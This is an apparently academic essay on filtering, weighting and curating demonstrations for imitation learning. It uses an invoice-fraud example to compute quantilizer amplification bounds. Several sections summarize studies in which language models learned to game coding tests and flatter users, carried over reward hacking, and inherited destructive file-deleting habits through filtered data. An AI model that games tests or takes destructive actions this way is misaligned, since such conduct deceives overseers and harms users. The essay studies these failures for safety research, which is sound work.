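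The cost bound has to count both steps too. At $50,000 per fraud, the average hidden loss is $500 per episode in the original recordings and $2,500 in the filtered ones. Someone who measured the loss before filtering would calculate that the quantilizer loses at most $5,000 per episode, but it actually loses $25,000. Measuring the loss on the filtered data gives the right bound.

When both steps use the same score, taking the fastest tenth of the fastest fifth is equivalent to using a single quantilizer with q = 0.02. Splitting the selection into two steps only makes people less likely to count the part done by the filter. If the steps use different scores, the limit is still 1/(f·q), but an episode has to rank high on both to reach it.

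Selection is easier to add up when measured in bits. Keeping a fraction f of the data is log₂(1/f) bits of selection, so each halving adds one bit. This is also the KL divergence, in bits, of the filtered data from the original.

| Selection step | Largest amplification | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the worst 5% | 1.05 | 0.07 |
| Keep the best half | 2 | 1 |
| Keep the best fifth | 5 | 2.3 |
| Quantilize at q = 0.1 | 10 | 3.3 |
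| Keep the best 1% | 100 | 6.6 |

Whether outcome filtering is dangerous depends mostly on where the cutoff is. Keeping the best fifth of the data and then quantilizing at q = 0.1 applies 5.6 bits of optimization. At 6.6 bits, a behavior that makes up 1% of the data and always scores highest would be the only one left. Dropping the worst 5% applies only about 0.07 bits, and it raises fraud in the invoice records from 1% to at most 1.05%.

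### Filters that ignore the score

Designers also filter for reasons unrelated to the score, such as incomplete paperwork. No filter that keeps a fraction g of the data can multiply any episode's share by more than 1/g. If the company drops 1,900 honest episodes with missing documents, and the fraudster's forged documents are complete, fraud rises from 1% to 1.23% of the data. A random filter leaves the expected share of fraud unchanged.

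This changes if the designer tries many filters and keeps the one that works best. Suppose one clerk committed all 100 frauds, and the designer trains on a random half of the staff. Half of these subsets include the fraudster, and 2% of their episodes are fraudulent, so the average over all subsets is still 1%. Suppose the designer instead trains a clone on each of ten random halves and deploys the one that closes invoices fastest. With probability 99.9%, at least one of the ten halves includes the fraudster. If fraud speeds up a clone more than ordinary differences among clerks do, the deployed clone will have learned from data that is 2% fraud.

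The score was used only to choose among the ten filters, not within any of them. Picking the best of M random filters adds at most log₂(M) bits of selection, and the total never exceeds log₂(1/g) because that limit applies to each filter. A designer who compares many curation rules by the proxy score of the finished policy should count the bits added by that comparison too.

### Weighting demonstrations by reward

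Reward-weighted imitation keeps every demonstration but counts the better ones more. The usual weight for an episode with score R is exp(R/β), which comes from the KL penalty that designers often use in reinforcement learning. Suppose we want the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(e)R(e) − β KL(π‖D).

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one episode to another can't help, so R(e) − β ln(π(e)/D(e)) must be the same for every episode. Solving for π gives

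π(e) = D(e) exp(R(e)/β)/Z,

where Z is the average of exp(R/β) over the recordings. A clone trained with these weights reproduces the weighted frequencies, which are exactly this policy. So reward-weighted imitation aims at the same policy as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, without any reinforcement learning.

It also has the same weakness, in that nothing fixes the amplification factor in advance. Suppose the fraudster closes 12 invoices an hour, competent clerks close 6 and low-skill clerks close 3. After weighting, fraud makes up 7% of the data at β = 3, 18% at β = 2 and 82% at β = 1. A designer who tunes β by watching how fast the policy works could easily go from 2 to 1 without realizing how much the share of fraud had grown.

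*Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of methods that weight single actions instead of whole episodes. The weight depends on how much better an action's estimated future reward is than the average in that state. Very large weights make training unstable, so implementations usually clip them. As β shrinks, clipped weighting approaches a rule that keeps better-than-average actions and drops the rest. Clipping also restores a limit on amplification, equal to the largest allowed weight divided by the average weight.

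Brandfonbrener and colleagues replace the weights with a filter at each state. Their method estimates the future reward of each recorded action, samples other actions from a clone of the demonstrators, and keeps the recorded action only if its estimate is higher than those of a fraction τ of the samples. The filtered policy is a quantilizer with q = 1 − τ at every step. They prefer filtering partly because earlier work found that weights have little effect on how large, flexible networks learn. If so, reward-weighted imitation may amplify less in practice than the formula implies, but a designer couldn't rely on that.

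They call the method safe because it encourages only actions that appear in the data. This helps when the recorded behavior is safe, but it doesn't rule out a recorded fraud. Selecting at every step also lets small increases in probability compound. In the three-step supplier fraud, using a 0.1-quantilizer at each step raised the probability of fraud from 1% to 100%.

The choice of τ also determines how much data is left. In their bound on how much the policy improves, the main error terms grow roughly as (1 − τ)^−1.5, so they are about 11 times larger at τ = 0.9 than at τ = 0.5. This may explain what happened to Carey's smaller datasets.

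### When a good result was luck

Filtering by outcome matches quantilization only if the demonstrator's actions determine the score. Suppose 1,000 people each record one episode, and 900 of them play safe and always score 10. The other 100 gamble, with a 20% chance of scoring 30 and an 80% chance of scoring −20, so they average −10. If 20 of the gamblers win, as expected, and a designer keeps the top 2% of episodes, every remaining episode is a winning gamble, and the clone learns to gamble every time.

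| Data kept | Gamblers among those kept | Clone's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10% | 8 |
| Top 92% | 2% | 9.6 |
| Top 10% | 20% | 6 |
| Top 2% | 100% | −10 |

The strictest filter produces a policy that does much worse than plain imitation on the score used to select the demonstrations. The limit of 1/f still holds, since gambling became only ten times more common and the limit was 50. A true quantilizer would choose the safe action, because it ranks actions by their expected score. The filter ranks results, which depend on both the action and luck, and the clone can copy only the action. A mild filter does help here, because it removes the 80 people who gambled and lost.

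*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that more data doesn't fix this. In its example, the recordings contain three actions in equal numbers, where one always gives a reward of 1 and the other two are gambles. A third of the episodes with a reward of exactly 1 came from a gamble that loses 2.5 on average. A policy cloned from those episodes therefore earns (−2.5 + 2 × 1)/3, or about −0.17, on average, while always choosing the safe action earns 1.

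Models such as Decision Transformer learn to predict the next action given the return the user wants. Asking such a model for a high return amounts to filtering by outcome when the model is used. Paster and colleagues prove that these models can reliably achieve a goal only if reaching it in the recordings didn't depend on chance. They note that most of the standard tests had little randomness, which hid the problem.

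Their remedy, ESPER, scores groups of similar episodes instead of single ones. It sorts episodes into clusters that help predict the agent's actions but not the environment's responses, then labels each episode with its cluster's average return. In a version of Connect Four with a partly random opponent, ESPER scored 0.99 out of 1, against 0.80 for the ordinary approach. In the puzzle game 2048, it scored 0.81 against 0.57.

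A designer who knows who made each recording can more simply average each person's results. With ten episodes per person, a gambler has to win at least seven times to average more than 10. There is only about an 8% chance that any of the 100 gamblers wins that often.

Averaging works less well for rare disasters. If skipping a safety check causes a disaster once in 100 episodes, a filter that drops bad outcomes removes that one episode and keeps the other 99. The clone then learns to skip the check from data in which skipping it never causes harm.

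### The case for filtering

Filtering by results can make policies much better. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, start from demonstrations that all succeeded, and ask which of them a robot can actually copy. For example, people sometimes pick up a spoon by the edge of its bowl, and the robot tends to drop it when it tries this. Their method, Demo-SCORE, has four steps:

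1. Clone all the demonstrations.
2. Run the clone at several stages of its training and record which attempts succeed.
3. Train a small classifier to predict success from the robot's state, and check it on attempts from a different stage.
4. Drop the demonstrations whose average predicted success is below a threshold, and train again.

In a simulated task of fitting a square nut onto a peg, this raised average success from 79.9% to 94.4%. Ten attempts per stage were enough to reach 92.0%. On four tasks with real robot arms, the average gain was almost 30 percentage points, with 30 trials for each policy. In a long task with a cup and jelly beans, the original policy never finished, and the new one finished 20% of the time.

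Demo-SCORE selected modestly. On the square-nut task, it dropped between 16% and 67% of the demonstrations, so its amplification factor was between 1.2 and 3. Chen and colleagues caution that filtering leaves the policy with less experience of unusual states, and recommend it only for the final stage of training.

*CUPID* estimates how each demonstration affects the policy's success. It runs the cloned policy and records the results. For each demonstration, it estimates whether slightly more weight in training would have made the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. Demonstrations estimated to make failure more likely get low scores.

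Choosing demonstrations by their results can find a good strategy that only a minority uses, which methods based on agreement tend to discard. In one experiment, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin into place, and the rest picked it up first. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding became unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed. After curation with CUPID, the policy succeeded 84% to 88% of the time. Demo-SCORE couldn't help, because it needs some successes to learn from. DemInf, the label-free score based on mutual information, was lower for the pick-up demonstrations because they varied more.

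The gains depend on the task. On one two-armed task, CUPID combined with a quality score beat a published policy while using less than a third of the 300 demonstrations. On the Square task, removing almost any demonstrations made the policy worse.

In these experiments, the researchers measured something close to what they wanted. A nut is either on the peg or it isn't, and a successful attempt is unlikely to have done much unnoticed harm. Invoices closed per hour leaves out much more, including whether the invoices were closed honestly. If fraud closes invoices faster, a method that accurately finds the demonstrations responsible for a high score would keep the fraudulent ones, and a more accurate method would keep them more reliably.

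A filter is most useful when it scores episodes on something that later selection will ignore. Suppose the company audits all 10,000 episodes, catches 60% of the frauds and flags no honest ones. Dropping the flagged episodes cuts fraud from 1% to 0.4%. A 0.1-quantilizer on a policy cloned from the remaining episodes would then raise fraud to 4%, compared with 10% without the audit. Filtering by speed, the same score the quantilizer uses, could only have increased fraud.

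Even filtering by the same score has practical advantages. Picking from the top 2% of a clone's behavior takes about 50 samples per decision, while picking from the top tenth of a filtered clone takes about ten. Filtering also keeps the policy from using its capacity on poor work. A designer can get these benefits without extra risk by counting the filter toward the total amplification. For example, if the filter drops half the data and the limit is tenfold amplification, the quantilizer's q should be 0.2 instead of 0.1.

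### Filtering round after round

A fixed dataset limits how far anyone can filter, because even keeping only the single best of 10,000 recordings applies just 13 bits or so of selection. Expert iteration removes this limit by generating new data. A model produces several answers to each prompt, a scorer picks the best, and the model trains on the chosen answers. The improved model then generates the next batch.

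Suppose a model commits fraud in 1% of its episodes, fraudulent episodes always score highest, and in each round the model learns perfectly from the best of every five episodes. The fraud rate rises to 4.9% after one round, then 22%, 72% and 99.8%. Each round can multiply the rate by at most five, but over 15 rounds that limit compounds to 5^15, or about 30 billion, which is too large to offer any protection.

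Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024), in *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, ran 15 such rounds on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using the best of five answers to each of 400 prompts per round. The prompts came from four sets of tasks on which a dishonest or unhelpful answer could earn a high score, for example by agreeing with the user's opinion. On four other sets, which had more serious ways to cheat and were not used in training, the model then cheated 2.6 times as often as before. The increases ranged from 1 percentage point on an email-sorting task to 19 points on a task of choosing between two pieces of code.

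The model's private reasoning also changed. It thought more often about what the user believed and how someone would grade its answer. This suggests that selection had favored a way of thinking that helps in many tasks, not just particular answers. If so, a limit on amplification addresses only part of the danger, because it applies only to the situations in which the filter made its choices.

A smaller experiment in the same work is closer to ordinary filtering. The researchers trained one copy of the model on a set of its own answers to opinion questions, and another on only the flattering answers from that set. The second copy got higher scores by cheating on most of the other tasks, though not on the email and code tasks. It also did worse on tasks where cheating didn't help.

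These experiments exaggerate the problem in some ways. At least half of the training prompts rewarded cheating, far more than in normal training. The ways to cheat were also very simple, and both models were versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Later results are mixed. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* reports that models trained on examples of harmless cheating found new ways to cheat, and in some cases became more broadly misaligned. In a reply under the post, one of the researchers adds that on some questions the trained models were worse than the original model at avoiding a behavior the scorer would penalize. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had learned to pursue reward in general.

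EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tested models on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. After training on some exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models more often used others they hadn't been trained on. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models did so only when the researchers explicitly asked them to cheat. How far exploit training generalizes therefore depends heavily on the model.

Repeated attempts can also lead a model to cheat without further training. *Honesty to Subterfuge* found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini sometimes gamed a task's specification after repeatedly reflecting on their earlier attempts within a single context.

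### Rankings that lead beyond the demonstrators

A policy cloned from filtered demonstrations can do only what some demonstrator did, apart from its own errors. Methods that learn a reward from ranked demonstrations are designed to remove this limit. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduced T-REX, which trains a network to assign a reward to each state so that higher-ranked demonstrations get a higher total, and then trains a policy to maximize that reward.

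T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games, often with more than twice the score. In Q*bert, the best demonstration scored 800 and T-REX scored about 32,000 by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstrator had done. The learned reward was a poor guide to the real score in this game, so the success was partly accidental. In Hero, the best demonstration scored 13,235 and T-REX scored zero. In Pong, the learned reward favored long games without a clear winner.

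The rankings don't have to be very accurate. In a simulated robot task, T-REX tolerated errors in about 15% of the pairwise comparisons. When paid workers ranked the Atari demonstrations, they got between 63% and 88% of the comparisons right, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. These results suggest that T-REX can tolerate random mistakes, but a ranking by speed would make the same mistake every time by placing the fraudulent invoices first.

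*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, the method that ranks trajectories by how much noise was added. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. In Q*bert it scored about 22,500, against 850 for the best demonstration, by exploiting a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

They also prove a condition under which such a method must beat the demonstrator. The gap between the best possible return and the demonstrator's return has to exceed a term for imperfect training plus

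2E/(1 − γ),

where E is the largest error of the learned reward in any state and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.99, the expression is 200 times E. A large error in one state that no demonstrator ever visited is enough to void the guarantee.

For the same reason, these policies make poor base policies. Carey proves that if a strategy takes an action the demonstrators never take, its hidden loss could be arbitrarily large, however good the demonstrations were. A clone of the fastest invoice episodes can commit the clerk's fraud at most 1/f times as often as it occurs in the recordings. A policy trained to maximize a reward learned from the same ranking could commit a kind of fraud that appears in no recording, and a quantilizer built on that policy would treat the new fraud as ordinary behavior.

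## Does filtering remove what the bad demonstrators taught?

Selecting demonstrations by their results amplifies whatever behavior scores well. A designer who can recognize bad behavior could instead delete every recording that shows it. A policy that perfectly imitated the remaining data would never repeat the bad actions in any state the data covers. But real models generalize from what they copy, and some have picked up a bad tendency from data in which nobody acted on it.

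### Training on honest answers only

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, used coding problems that came with test cases, one of which was wrong. A model could pass every test only by cheating, which here meant writing a special case for the wrong one. They instructed GPT-4o mini to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and it cheated in 28% of its answers. They then built a training set without cheating:

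1. Sample ten answers to each problem and select honest ones, using a language model as the judge.
2. Drop any cheating answers that remain.
3. Check the rest by hand. This turned up two or three cheats that the judge had missed.
4. Delete the instruction about passing tests from the prompts, and train GPT-4o mini on the result.

The final set had only 146 answers, but the model trained on it cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. A copy trained on honest answers with the instruction left in place cheated less often than the original.

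Azarbal and colleagues also report that training on honest answers without the instruction produced nearly as much cheating as standard training on answers that all involved cheating. One reader of the post objected that this comparison is misleading, because the standard training kept the instruction in the prompt. A model trained that way may learn to cheat only when told to.

Another reader suspected that the answers weren't clean. In some of the post's examples, the model openly considered cheating before settling on an honest solution, and the reader thought the result would be only slightly surprising if all the answers were like that. Azarbal sampled ten answers at random and judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent. The researchers then had a language model classify the reasoning in the whole set. Half of the answers mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention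 to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one of the test cases was wrong.

The objection is mostly right about the cause. The filter checked how each answer ended, but the tendency was in the reasoning before that. With the instruction gone, nothing in the prompt explained the reasoning's focus on tests, so training taught the model to focus on them unprompted. Azarbal and colleagues accept this account, but they were surprised that the reasoning could influence the model more than the consistently honest endings did.

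To test whether the effect also had a hidden component, the researchers trained other models on GPT-4o mini's answers. Cheating rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had cheated often to begin with. In every model, training without the instruction led to more cheating than training with it, so at least part of the effect came from the content of the text. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o mini, so there may also be a hidden component. Training on the code without the reasoning would help separate the two, and the researchers agreed with readers that this was worth doing. They had confirmed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it.

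Filtering the reasoning as well as the result can help. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), a student model learned from reasoning that another model had written with access to the correct diagnosis. Some of that reasoning contained phrases that gave away the known answer, and the student later repeated them even when it had not been given the answer. A second student, trained on reasoning with nearly all such phrases removed, didn't repeat them and was significantly more accurate (p = 0.015). However, these phrases were easy to filter because they were recognizable.

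### Traits in data that look unrelated

In subliminal learning, a model passes on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues first reported this in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a "student" on the rest. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it sometimes says cats.

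Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the student and teacher sharing a starting point. If the teacher is a slightly altered copy of the student, a training step that brings the student's numbers closer to the teacher's also tends to move its other behavior toward the teacher's. They found no transfer between independently initialized models. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) also found that a shared starting point was necessary for transfer in controlled experiments where the student saw only outputs unrelated to the teacher's task.

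Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that bias transferred more weakly from teacher to student when the two were versions of a small language model, Pythia-160M, that differed in their initial weights, the order of their training data, or both. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
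|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability that the student names the teacher's favorite animal. Even the gain in the last row is larger than chance would produce, but the effect is usually tiny. Transfer between different Pythia models also tended to be strongest after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

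A shared starting point mattered less when the student learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next word, and the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Recordings of people contain only the actions they took, so the table is a better guide to ordinary behavior cloning than this result.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, and that it usually needed the same system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) in training and testing. One student model named wolves 50.4% of the time with the training prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. But Tang and colleagues found transfer after training all the weights of a much smaller model.

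Findings also conflict with earlier work on what carries the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the replies destroyed it. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer survived in Pythia models, though only 5% to 36% did in OLMo models. Scrambling is therefore an unreliable way to clean the data.

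Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested recorded actions, which are closer to demonstrations. They trained a teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for tasks that didn't call for deletion. They removed every plan containing any of 25 deletion-related patterns, such as "purge" or "wipe", and trained a student on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, the student's first real action was destructive 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. The 35.5% is an average of three training runs (59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%), so it is very uncertain.

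Some of that increase did not come from the teacher's habit. A student trained on plans in the same short format, from a teacher that preferred reversible actions, was destructive 6.9% of the time, and one whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks reached 16.4%. Dang and colleagues suggest that training on short plans teaches a model to commit to an action immediately. When they let the agents investigate before acting, both control students stayed near the untrained model's rate, but the biased student still began with a destructive action about 20 percentage points more often than the control with the matching format. In that setting, the biased student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of its episodes.

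Using a language model as a stricter filter didn't help. It removed only one of the 1,200 retained plans it reviewed, and students trained on the rest were destructive 41.8% of the time. The retained plans were, if anything, slightly more cautious than the control teacher's, so a student that copied only their visible choices should have become safer.

Dang and colleagues raise the possibility that filtering itself passed on the biased teacher's habit. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, and the remaining plans covered only 22 to 52 of the 60 different prompts. The pattern of what is missing could reveal the habit even if every remaining plan is harmless. But transfer also occurred in larger models, where the filter removed little, so this can't be the whole explanation.

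### Should we expect this from people?

Subliminal learning in the strict sense is unlikely with human demonstrators. A person isn't an altered copy of the model that learns from them, so training the model to imitate the person's honest work has no special tendency to pass on their dishonesty. The small transfer between unrelated models is only weak evidence that people would pass on traits this way, since even those models are far more alike than a model and a person.

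If clerks draft their work with an AI assistant built on the same model as the clone, the recordings are partly the assistant's, and its traits could pass to the clone. Selecting the recordings with a model could also pass on traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that produces subliminal learning by selecting existing data according to how well they agree with a biased model. A company that lets a language model pick its best demonstrations could therefore transmit that model's biases, even though people produced every recording.

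The effect that Azarbal and colleagues found is much more likely with human demonstrators, because it requires only recordings that show a tendency and a filter that checks for something else. Suppose 30 of the 9,900 invoice episodes without a fraudulent payment show the fraudster registering a fake supplier and entering its bill, then backing out before approving it. A filter that deletes fraudulent payments keeps all 30, so the clone will begin a fraud in about 0.3% of its episodes. The remaining data never show anyone approving these bills, but clerks approve 95% of bills in general, and a model that treats similar bills alike may well approve these too.

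Recordings can also lose their context, as the prompts did when the researchers deleted the instruction. If a manager told clerks to rush at the end of each quarter and nobody recorded the order, the clone learns to rush all year. Filtering would not prevent this, because someone reviewing the finished invoices would find nothing to delete.

### What an imperfect detector leaves behind

The filter in the coding experiment was nearly perfect at the task it was designed for. If the company instead had a detector that caught 90% of the 100 fraudulent episodes and wrongly dropped 5% of the other 9,900, then 10 fraudulent episodes and 9,405 others would remain. The share of fraudulent episodes would fall from 1% to 10/9,415, or about 0.11%.

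If a detector misses a share m of the bad episodes and wrongly drops a share d of the good ones, it multiplies the odds of bad behavior by m/(1 − d). Here that is 0.1/0.95, which cuts the odds by a factor of about 9.5. If the surviving frauds still score highest, about 1.1% of a 0.1-quantilizer's output is fraudulent. The filter roughly offsets the tenfold increase in fraud from selecting at q = 0.1, but at q = 0.01 fraud reaches 10.6% of the output.

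The ten frauds that survive filtering are the ones that look most like good work, with a plausible supplier and forged paperwork that explains away the missing order. Running the same detector again won't catch nine of these ten, because it will make the same errors on them.

For the same reason, a company gains little by using the same detector to clean the data and to monitor the finished system. Suppose the detector catches all careless fraud but no careful fraud, and the monitor blocks whatever it catches. Without filtering, the clone attempts fraud in 1% of episodes and succeeds in 0.1%. After filtering, it attempts fraud in only 0.11% of episodes, but all of these attempts are careful, so about 0.11% still get through. If the detector's mistakes were random, filtering and monitoring together would let through only about 0.01%. The company would do better to clean the data with one kind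 of evidence, such as calls to suppliers, and monitor with another.

(Ten recordings may also be too few to teach the fraud at all. Most of the backdoor experiments with language models needed at least 20 bad examples, though a clone can copy even one recording in a state that nobody else reached.)

The honest episodes that the detector drops are not random either. Bills with no matching order appear in all 100 fraudulent episodes, including the ten that survive filtering, and in 50 honest ones, where the clerk rejects them. If the detector drops 5% of the 50 honest rejections, the clone approves such bills about 17% of the time, down from 67% without filtering. But a detector that treats a missing order as suspicious might drop all 50. The remaining data would then contain ten approvals and no rejections, so the clone would approve every such bill. Fraud would make up 0.11% of the remaining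 data in both cases, so a designer who checked only that figure wouldn't notice the difference.

A designer can catch more fraud by accepting more false alarms. A detector that catches 99% of the fraud and drops 30% of the honest episodes leaves one fraudulent episode in 6,931, or about 0.014%. But it also discards thousands of honest episodes, probably including most of the unusual ones.

### Deleting or labeling

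A designer can label suspicious recordings instead of discarding them. In conditional training, a model learns to predict each piece of data given a score for its quality, and the user later asks for output with a good score. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) found in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* that this reduced undesirable text by up to a factor of ten while maintaining performance on other tasks. It also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback.

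*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak's thesis, compares five training objectives and finds that conditional training beat the others except in two cases. Filtering did better on HumanEval, a code-writing test, and a method that directly penalizes bad text was better at resisting attempts to provoke toxic replies.

With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, training on all the labeled recordings and then asking for "good" work would give the same policy as training only on the recordings labeled "good". Label errors therefore do the same damage as filter errors, and in the invoice office the model would still commit fraud in 0.11% of episodes when asked for "good" work. Labeling helps in practice because real data are limited and a model can learn something about the task even from bad recordings.

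The drawback is that the model also learns the policy in the flagged episodes. The detector flags 585 episodes, 90 of them fraudulent, so a clone asked for "flagged" work commits fraud about 15% of the time. Anyone who can change the label can raise the fraud rate from 0.11% to about 15% without any further selection. If the agent can choose the label and flagged work is faster, a quantilizer may choose "flagged". The label therefore has to be set outside the agent's control.

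Fine-tuning data can also be labeled, by writing training prompts that ask for the bad behavior. Anthropic tested this method, called inoculation prompting, on data in which models cheated on coding tests. A model trained with prompts that requested the cheating still learned to solve the problems but didn't learn to cheat when given an ordinary prompt. Changing the prompt in irrelevant ways had much less effect. Anthropic's explanation is that when the prompt already produces the behavior, training puts little pressure on the model to change. The opposite happened to GPT-4o mini, which learned to think about tests because its training prompts no longer gave it a reason to.

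Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue for keeping some bad data even without labels. They trained language models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean text plus varying amounts from 4chan, a web forum known for abusive posts, so that the forum's share ranged from 0% to 25%. They scored the toxicity of each model's output from 0 to 100, with and without steering, which adjusts a model's internal activations as it writes.

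| Toxicity on the ToxiGen test | Clean data only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The bad data made the model worse without treatment but better with it. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model that has seen more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so steering can suppress it with less effect on everything else. The benefit peaked at around 10% bad data. However, strong steering made the model trained with 4chan data noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Two earlier methods that labeled toxic text during pretraining scored 22.0 and 19.0 on the same test, about as well as strong steering of the clean model, and did less damage to text prediction.

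If the cautious agent samples from the pretrained model without steering it, the first row of the table matters most for the base policy, because bad data only hurts such an agent. A designer who steers the model first would have to treat the steered version as the base policy and measure its bad behavior again. Steering also needs examples of what to steer away from. Toxic language is relatively easy to recognize, but steering would probably miss the same careful fraud that the detector misses.

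Deleting data has worked best for knowledge that a model can't easily acquire any other way. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text related to biological weapons. Their strongest filter dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a blocklist, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents. They made the filter deliberately too broad so that it would miss little. The models knew far less about the dangerous topics, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

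The effect of filtering also lasted. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, and the filtered models resisted more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. Circuit breaking, another safeguard, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. It quickly failed when they fine-tuned on ordinary encyclopedia text, which did not affect the filtered models.

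Filtering didn't stop the models from using dangerous information in the prompt, but circuit breaking did, so the two methods complement each other. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

Invoice fraud is much harder to filter out than weapon-making, which takes rare knowledge that a model can lack if the documents containing it are removed. Invoice fraud consists of registering a supplier, entering a bill and approving it, which honest clerks do every day. A clone trained without any fraudulent recordings still has all the skills that fraud requires, and the filter has changed only how likely it is to combine them. A supplier can still get a fraudulent bill approved by making it resemble ordinary work.

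## Can a learner hold back where its demonstrators disagree?

Filtering out bad demonstrations works only if someone can recognize them. A designer who can't may instead build a learner that abstains, either declining to act or asking a person, when the demonstrations don't make clear what to do. Some learners abstain when they have too little data to know what the demonstrators would do, and others when the demonstrators disagree.

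### The pessimistic imitator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator for situations where nobody can reset the environment after a mistake. It starts with a large collection of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. At every step it does the following:

1. Update each model's weight according to how well it has predicted the demonstrator's actions so far.
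2. Rank the models by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and the models above it.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models assigns to it.
4. With whatever probability is left over, ask the demonstrator to choose, and learn from the answer.

Suppose α is 0.05 and three models have weights of 0.70, 0.27 and 0.03. The third model's weight is below 0.05, so the imitator drops it. For some unusual bill, the first model assigns probability 0.8 to rejecting it, 0.2 to calling the supplier and 0 to approving it. The second assigns 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The imitator rejects the bill with probability 0.6, calls the supplier with probability 0.1, never approves the bill on its own, and asks the clerk with probability 0.3.

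As long as the imitator keeps the true model of the demonstrator in its set of models, it never takes an action with higher probability than the demonstrator would. The true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's prior weight. If α is a thousandth of w, that probability is at least 99.9%.

The imitator also has to ask for help less and less often, though it may never stop entirely. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubed probability of asking, summed over all steps, has a finite expected total. For example, the probability could fall as t^(−0.4), which would mean about 6,600 requests in the first million steps.

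They tested the method on a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three clients. The agent chooses four features for each restaurant, such as whether it has a Michelin star, with probabilities that depend on the client. A client quits when there is strong evidence that someone is using the wrong probabilities. The imitator considered about half a million models of the agent. There were 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and about 12,300 steps in each run called for a recommendation. The imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit.

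The theorems are much weaker than this result. If all the models start with equal weight, the limit on the sum of cubes for this example is about 2 × 10^50, which is far too large to constrain a run of 32,768 steps. The guarantee about rare events is also weak. Including the steps where the demonstrator chooses, an action's probability can be up to 1 + θ times its probability under the demonstrator, where θ is the probability of asking. These factors multiply, so at θ = 0.05 an event could become 131 times likelier over 100 steps. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that events that are unlikely enough under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. But even with two actions, w = 0.5, α = 0.05 and 100 steps, their formula gives a limit below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause with probability less than 10^−600. The useful part of the guarantee is that an action the demonstrator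 never takes keeps probability zero.

All of this assumes that the collection includes the true model, which they admit is often unrealistic, and that the designer can estimate w well enough to choose α.

### How many requests?

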